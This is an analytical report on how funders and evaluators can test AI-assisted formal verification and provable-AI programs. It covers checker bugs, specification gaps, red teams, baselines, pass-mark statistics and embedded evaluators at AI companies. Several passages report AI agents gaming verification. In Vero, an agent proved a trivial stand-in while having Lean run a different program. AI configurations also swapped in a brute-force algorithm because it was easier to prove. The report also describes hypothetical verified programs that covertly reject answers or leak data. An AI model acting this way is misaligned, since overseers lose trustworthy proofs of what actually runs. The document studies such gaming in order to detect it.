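If the checker has a bug, it may accept an invalid proof. An evaluator can guard against this by running a second, independently written checker, which is less likely to have the same bug. In the FORALL-LEAN-AGENT results, a second checker passed all 69 proofs it examined in one setup and 62 of 70 in another. The other eight aren't necessarily invalid, because a checker can also run out of time or lack a feature that the proof uses, but someone should find out why they didn't pass.

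The software around the checker may be a more common source of errors, because researchers often write it anew for each study. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified programs to check untrusted solvers' answers. One of these programs rejected a bad answer, but two early readings indicated that it had accepted the answer, because the researchers had taken them from the wrong point in a chain of commands.

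Such mistakes can lower scores too. Yao found that the original vericoding software read only the first block of code in a model's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more than one block in over half of its replies, often to correct an earlier one, and the software ignored the corrections.

An evaluator can test the whole proof-checking setup by submitting a few proofs known to be valid and a few known to be invalid, then confirming that it accepts the valid ones and rejects the invalid ones. This test is easy to automate and would catch many crude errors, though probably not a subtle bug in the checker itself.

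### A proof about a different program

While developing Vero, Ye and colleagues found an ingenious submission for a program that finds the shortest path through a network. The agent had written one version of the program for the proof, defining it as "whatever answer satisfies the specification." This version was trivial to prove correct, but a computer couldn't run it. The agent then told Lean to run a different program instead.

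The program that ran apparently worked. It gave the same answers as the reference program on 20,440 networks, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the trick. But the proof provided no evidence about the program that ran. Vero's grader now rejects any submission that uses this feature in the program.

An evaluator would have found the problem by replacing the running program with one that always returned zero, because the proof would still have passed. This test can be automated, and it works for any proof that is supposed to be about the code itself. If the proof still passes with a broken program, either the specification is too weak to rule that program out or the proof is about something else.

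Engineers may also knowingly leave a gap between proof and program. *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (Crichton, 2026) gives the example of engineers who verify a design in TLA+, a language for describing systems, and then write the real program in Rust. TLA+ can't check whether the Rust code follows the design. Engineers can compare the two on many inputs, but this testing can miss errors on inputs they didn't try.

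Proofs about compiled code leave less unchecked than proofs about source code. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude's security proofs for open-source libraries cover the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They still depend on an accurate description of how the processor carries out each instruction. An evaluator can automatically compare the verified file with the one on the customer's machine, but checking the description against the processor requires tests on real hardware and people who know the processor well.

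### Whether it is the right specification

A specification can pass all of these checks and still describe the wrong program. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader would expect [1, 2, 3, 4] and another would expect [1, 3, 4], with both 2s removed. Each reading allows exactly one output, so a specification for either would reject every altered output and score perfectly, but only the person who made the request knows which reading is right.

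Code that implements a published standard can at least be compared with the standard's text. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes AI-written code for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, in which one routine always packed two bits into each number. That was correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The proof was complete, and the smallest version passed its tests. Only examples with known answers for the larger versions exposed the error.

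Evaluators can prepare such examples in advance. Someone who knows the software's purpose but hasn't seen the builders' specification writes down what the software should do in particular cases. The builders receive these requirements only after they have finished. The tests run automatically, but choosing the cases takes judgment, because tests written from the builders' specification would repeat its mistakes.

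Requirements that nobody wrote down are especially hard to notice. One Vero repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest cost, using an efficient but complicated algorithm. The specification had no speed requirement, and three of the four AI configurations replaced the algorithm with a program that tries every possible assignment, which is much easier to prove correct. With 20 workers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, so a computer that tried a billion a second would need 77 years.

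An omission in a specification can also leave room for sabotage. The main theorem in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* guarantees that when the verified program accepts a solver's answer, the answer is correct. A program that secretly rejected some correct answers would still satisfy the theorem, and so would one that copied its input to an extra output channel. Both programs are hypothetical, but the argument follows from the theorem's wording. The paper concludes that people have to review the specification, and that they could demand a second theorem guaranteeing that the program accepts every correct answer. ARIA's red team could look for similar omissions.

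Tools can make this review easier. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which generates several programs from one request, finds inputs on which their results differ, and has the user pick the correct result. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent with TiCoder. The study used only short benchmark problems.

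## Which practices carry over to provable AI programs

Funders have combined outside tests, baselines and funding decisions in very different ways.

| Program | Who tested | Who paid the testers | Baseline | Withheld tests | Effect on funding | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech tests | NIST | US government | Earlier and rival systems | Yes | Helped justify the program | Teams' scores |
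| ACE | IARPA | IARPA | Control group | Yes, future events | Four of five teams dropped | Winner's account |
| HACMS | Draper Laboratory, AIS and Oxford | DARPA | Original vehicles | Red team chose its attacks | No planned cuts | Red team's summary |
| STAC | Apogee, using two other companies' programs | DARPA | Control team | Yes | None reported | Most of the control team's scores, few of the others' |
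| HACCS | The builders, then a government laboratory | DARPA | None stated | None stated | No fixed rule | None |
| GARD | Government evaluator | DARPA | Existing defenses | No | Scores weighed with other measures | Testing tools, no team scores |
| PROVERS | Red team and Sandia | DARPA | Systems before improvement | Attacks only | No minimum score | None from the testers |
| QBI | Government-led team | DARPA | None | No shared test | Decides who advances | Names of companies that advance |
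| Accelerator | Government team | DARPA | System before improvement | Attacks only | No penalty announced | None yet |
| Safeguarded AI's security projects | One red team | ARIA | None in the call | Red team chooses its attacks | No fixed rule | Specifications and proofs; attack reports optional |

No program in the table used every practice. ACE came closest, but its results were the easiest to score because forecasts could eventually be checked against what happened. HACMS and STAC tested security more thoroughly than the other programs but had no known penalty for a bad result.

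### What each practice depends on

Paying testers separately helps only if the builders can't take away the testers' access or suppress their findings. The HACMS red team had this protection, and its report is the main reason anyone knows about the vehicles' remaining flaws.

A red team also needs a fair chance of success. Before the first attack, the funder has to decide which attacks count. It also has to allow enough time for them and plant a few flaws to measure how many the team misses.

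A baseline should represent the best that people could do without the program's technology. The original HACMS quadcopter was a poor baseline for judging the value of proof, because even its radio link was unencrypted.

Withheld tests need a correct answer key. People can check a transcript by listening to the recording, but STAC's test writers couldn't be sure that their "safe" programs were safe. The tests also have to resemble the work people want the system to do.

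A numerical target is useful if the team can't change what the target counts. HACCS teams could have done this with lines of code. A go/no-go milestone makes sense for a step that later work depends on, if the test reliably distinguishes good teams from weak ones. Cutting the lowest-ranked teams also requires a shared test, and the funder should avoid losing the only team with a particular approach. The records of QBI and ARPA-E show that funders can cut teams, but they don't show whether the funders cut the right ones.

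Finally, publication helps outsiders only if it includes the failures and the effort behind each test.

### Verified software

These conditions are easiest to meet for conventional software. Suppose a team promises to write a program that unpacks compressed files from strangers, and to prove that the program never writes outside its own memory and that unpacking a correctly compressed file always returns the original.

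An evaluator can measure nearly everything that matters. It can run the same automatic checks on the proof as on an AI-written one. It can unpack thousands of withheld files and time the unpacking. A red team can attack the program, and a control team can try to secure an existing program with ordinary tools. The evaluator can also change the file format without warning and measure how long the engineers take to repair the proof.

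The specification may still have gaps. It might, for example, allow a tiny file that expands until it fills the disk. But once somebody points this out, the developers and their customers can probably agree on a limit. The proof also assumes that the processor and operating system behave as described, and the evaluator can test that assumption on the machines that customers use. DARPA's practices therefore carry over almost unchanged.

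### A learned controller with an agreed physical model

In an invented example, a neural network controls the drain of a factory's water tank, which overflows at 5 meters. The engineers agree on a physical model in which incoming water raises the level by at most 2 centimeters per second, and the open drain lowers it by at least 3. The team proves that the network opens the drain fully whenever the level is above 4 meters, so the tank can't overflow if the model is right.

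The evaluator can check this proof the same way it would check a proof about ordinary software. It also has to estimate how often the model is wrong, which is the ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation. It can do this by recording the level every second and looking for changes that the model doesn't allow.

This takes a lot of data. Suppose the factory wants the chance of a model error to be at most 1 percent a year. At exactly that rate, 300 years of operation would produce three errors on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 percent. So an evaluator who relies only on error-free records needs about 300 years of them to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. A company with 300 similar tanks could collect those records in a year.

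The engineers would also have physical reasons to trust the model, since they can measure the pipe and work out how much water it can carry. Most model errors wouldn't cause a flood, so the 1 percent limit is stricter than it needs to be. But errors tend to cluster. A dry summer provides millions of error-free seconds but no information about what happens when leaves block the drain. A red team should therefore test the network with a blocked drain and with false sensor readings.

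The control could be a cheap float switch that opens the drain at 4 meters. In the model, the switch would prevent overflows just as well as the network, so the network has to be better in some other way, such as wasting less water, which the evaluator can also measure.

Most of DARPA's practices work for a learned controller, but the funder has to pay for measurements of the physical system as well as attacks on the software. A go/no-go milestone could require a valid proof and limit the number of model errors over an agreed period.

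### A general AI system with disputed goals

Suppose an AI system manages staffing, purchasing and schedules for a network of hospitals, and its developers want to prove that it is very unlikely to cause serious harm. The AI considers closing a small clinic and moving its doctors to a large hospital. People disagree about how many patients would give up on treatment because of the longer journey. They also disagree about whether the longer journey counts as harm, and whether shorter waits at the large hospital would make up for the longer journey.

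The evaluator can still check that the proof follows from the developers' assumptions, and can test part of the world model with the method IARPA used in ACE. The model would forecast future outcomes, such as next month's waiting times, so nobody could leak the answers in advance. The evaluator would then compare the model's Brier score with those of experienced managers and a standard AI model.

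However, a model with a good score may still be wrong about the plans the AI chooses. Suppose the AI compares 100 plans that would each harm 10 patients, and the model's estimates are right on average but typically off by about 2. The AI chooses the plan with the lowest estimate, which will usually be about 5. The model looks fairly accurate across all 100 plans, but it underestimates the harm by half for the one the AI carries out. An evaluator could measure this error by trying small, reversible plans, but not plans whose worst effects would take decades to appear or could never be undone.

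No test can settle the definition of harm, but an evaluator could ask patients, doctors and taxpayers to judge the same 200 outcomes and count how often the formal specification matches each group's judgments. This would reveal careless mistakes in the specification. Where the groups disagree with each other, it would only show how much.

The evaluator can probably help most by rerunning the proof under rival assumptions. If the guarantee holds under all of them, the dispute matters much less. If instead the upper limit on the probability of serious harm is one in a million under the developers' definition and one in 50 under the patients' definition, the people deciding whether to use the system know which assumption they are relying on.

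For a goal like this, a funder can attach milestones to parts of the work, such as the forecasts. It shouldn't attach one to a single safety score, because the score would depend mostly on whose assumptions the evaluator used.

### A pass mark of 12 out of 20

Even when a test measures the right thing, chance affects the result. Suppose a funder gives every team 20 withheld problems and keeps funding the teams that solve at least 12. It wants to keep teams that can solve 70 percent of such problems and drop teams that can solve only 50 percent.

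If a team solves each problem with probability *p*, its chance of solving exactly *k* out of *n* is

[*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a team must solve at least 12 of 20 problems to pass, a team with a 70 percent chance of solving each problem would fail about 11 percent of the time, and a team with a 50 percent chance would pass about 25 percent of the time. With three teams of each kind, the funder would fail at least one stronger team or pass at least one weaker team about 71 percent of the time.

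| Rule | 70% team fails | 50% team passes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 11% | 25% |
| 24 of 40 | 6% | 13% |
| 60 of 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 12 of 20, with a second test for teams that fail | 1% | 44% |
| 12 of 20 on both of two tests | 21% | 6% |
| 20 more problems for scores of 10 to 13, then 24 of 40 | 6% | 15% |

Using more problems in a go/no-go test reduces both the chance of cutting a good team and the chance of keeping a weak one. A second test may reduce one of these only by increasing the other. If teams that fail can try again, the funder keeps almost every good team but also nearly half of the weak ones. Requiring teams to pass twice cuts a fifth of the good ones.

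The last rule in the table is a decent compromise. It is nearly as accurate as giving everyone 40 problems, but only about 37 percent of the 70 percent teams and 53 percent of the 50 percent teams need the second set. The funder should announce the rule in advance so a program manager can't offer extra chances only to favorites.

The best pass mark depends on whether it is worse to drop a strong team or keep a weak one. Early in a program, when it is cheap to keep funding a team and few others are trying its approach, a funder might lower the mark to 10. A team with a 70 percent success rate would then fail only 2 percent of the time, but a team with a 50 percent success rate would pass 59 percent of the time.

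These figures assume that the problems are independent, but verification problems often aren't. A team that can't handle one library may fail every problem that uses it. In an extreme case, the 20 problems might form five groups of four, and a team might solve all or none of each group. It would then need to solve three of the five groups to pass. A 70 percent team would fail 16 percent of the time, and a 50 percent team would pass half the time. Twenty varied problems can therefore separate strong teams from weak ones better than 100 similar problems.

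### Controlling for progress in AI

A two-year program can look successful without contributing anything if AI improves quickly in the meantime. An evaluator can separate the program's contribution from the general improvement in AI by testing an old and a new AI model, each with and without the program's tools, on the same withheld problems. The results below are invented.

| | Without the program's tools | With the program's tools |
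|---|---|---|
| AI model from the start | 30% | 45% |
| AI model from the end | 75% | 80% |

The tools added 15 percentage points to the old model but only 5 to the new one. They still help, but general progress in AI has replaced most of their benefit.

The control team needs to use the models well, because Yao's scores on Lean tasks depended heavily on the setup. A control team that asked the model only once would be a very weak baseline. The evaluator should also include at least one open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, because a company may withdraw an older model before the program ends.

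If the funder repeats this comparison at every review, it can see when standard models start solving a team's problems without help. It could then give the team a harder goal or spend the money elsewhere. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award because it expected AI to improve in roughly this way. A control team could have let ARIA measure some of that improvement instead of predicting it.

### What testing would cost

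ARIA plans to spend 10 to 15 percent of its £20 million security call (£2 million to £3 million) on the red team. That doesn't seem excessive compared with STAC, where CyberPoint's testing contract alone was worth about 11 percent of the $53 million solicitation. If the other three testing companies received similar amounts, testing cost nearly half as much as the whole solicitation.

A control team with the same funding as one of ARIA's blue teams would cost another £2.5 million to £3.5 million. The control team and the red team would together take 23 to 33 percent of the budget. ARIA could then fund about one fewer blue team, which might well be worth it.

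A control team could be smaller and take part in only the first and last cycles. At ARIA's limit of £200,000 of computing per cycle, it would need up to £400,000 for computing, plus a few months of salaries. It would miss the cycles in between, but it could still separate the program's contribution from general progress in AI.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest recent experiment in outside testing of AI is taking place at companies rather than in a government program. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their organizations. Apollo Research, an AI testing group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late because some of the most serious risks arise while a company is still using the model internally.

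The main evaluator at Anthropic is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it makes heavy use of free access to their models. At OpenAI, the nonprofit Transluce is also working without payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

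Other evaluators have closer business ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic's own criteria require that evaluators neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it financially (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but a joint investment of this size gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. At OpenAI, the startup Goodfire will report mainly to the company's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

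Anthropic gives evaluators wider access than OpenAI does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, office space and internal tools. To study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

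Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI with access to a handful of models, including their raw written reasoning, and a selection of internal tests. Transluce describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people at OpenAI for four months. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic said that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

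The evaluators can publish much less than they see. Anthropic announced in October that it couldn't veto METR's reports and could demand redactions only in narrow categories. But for METR's study of AI R&D acceleration, it had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the missing material. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

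METR had less access when it examined four AI companies earlier in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Evaluators who see more of the information that competitors want may be able to publish a smaller share of it.

OpenAI's restrictions differ between evaluators. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

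There is some evidence that these evaluators are willing to disagree with the companies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR still cannot restrain Anthropic because it is too small, too close socially to AI companies and too dependent on Anthropic's permission. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

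The evaluators' dependence on the companies' permission seems the most serious of these problems. Midway through METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making its models more capable. OpenAI likewise decides whether Transluce gets any additional access it requests. A HACMS builder couldn't have cancelled part of the red team's assessment, because DARPA was paying both the builder and the red team.

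A public funder can avoid this by requiring access and publication in the builders' contracts. ARIA already does so for specifications and proofs. It could also adopt two practices from the company evaluators. METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and Transluce will report which of its access requests OpenAI declined.

### When teams game the measures

Any measure that affects funding gives teams a reason to improve the number instead of the system. This is a good objection to a single fixed measure, especially one the builders calculate themselves. It is weaker against realistic test problems withheld from the teams, because they have to get better at the work to score higher.

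An evaluator can also vary its checks without warning. Suppose it runs three of ten possible checks, chosen at random, in each cycle. A team that cheats in a way that only one check would catch has a 70 percent chance of getting through a cycle undetected. If it cheats the same way in all eight cycles, it has about a 6 percent chance of never being caught. The evaluator has to keep the list varied, since rotation won't catch a trick that all ten checks miss.

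### Theory that isn't ready for a test

Mathematicians working out how to describe an AI's effects on the world may have nothing to test after 12 months. A demand for early results could push them toward easier questions, an objection also raised in the 2005 dispute over DARPA's short reviews. This objection is largely right for theoretical work.

A funder could support theory teams for two or three years without dropping any for poor performance, and ask them at the start to name the first practical result that would follow if their ideas worked. It would test a team only when the team asked for a larger sum to build something. Alternatively, a funder could follow DARPA's AI Quantified program, in which theorists make predictions and separate teams test them. This suits theories about how models behave but wouldn't suit a new kind of logic.

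A team can abuse the exemption by calling its work theory for as long as it wants to avoid being tested. The funder can limit this by setting aside a fixed share of the budget for untested theory. It should also let teams that run out of time apply again, as DARPA did with Atom Computing.

### Too few qualified testers

The shortage of testers is harder to solve. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups are "woefully under-resourced" for the work that companies and governments ask of them. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, compared with about 137 on QBI's evaluation team.

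AI companies also compete to hire evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its rules for evaluators. These should reduce the conflict but may also make the job less attractive.

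Programs can use scarce testers more efficiently. Software can do routine checks on proofs, so experts can spend their time on specifications and world models. A funder can also have builders from one program test the work of another, as DARPA did when it paid Draper Laboratory to attack vehicles in HACMS and do research in STAC. Builders know which shortcuts other builders take, though the two groups may share some blind spots.

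If there still aren't enough testers, the funder can pay for fewer builders, which leaves the red team more time for each system.
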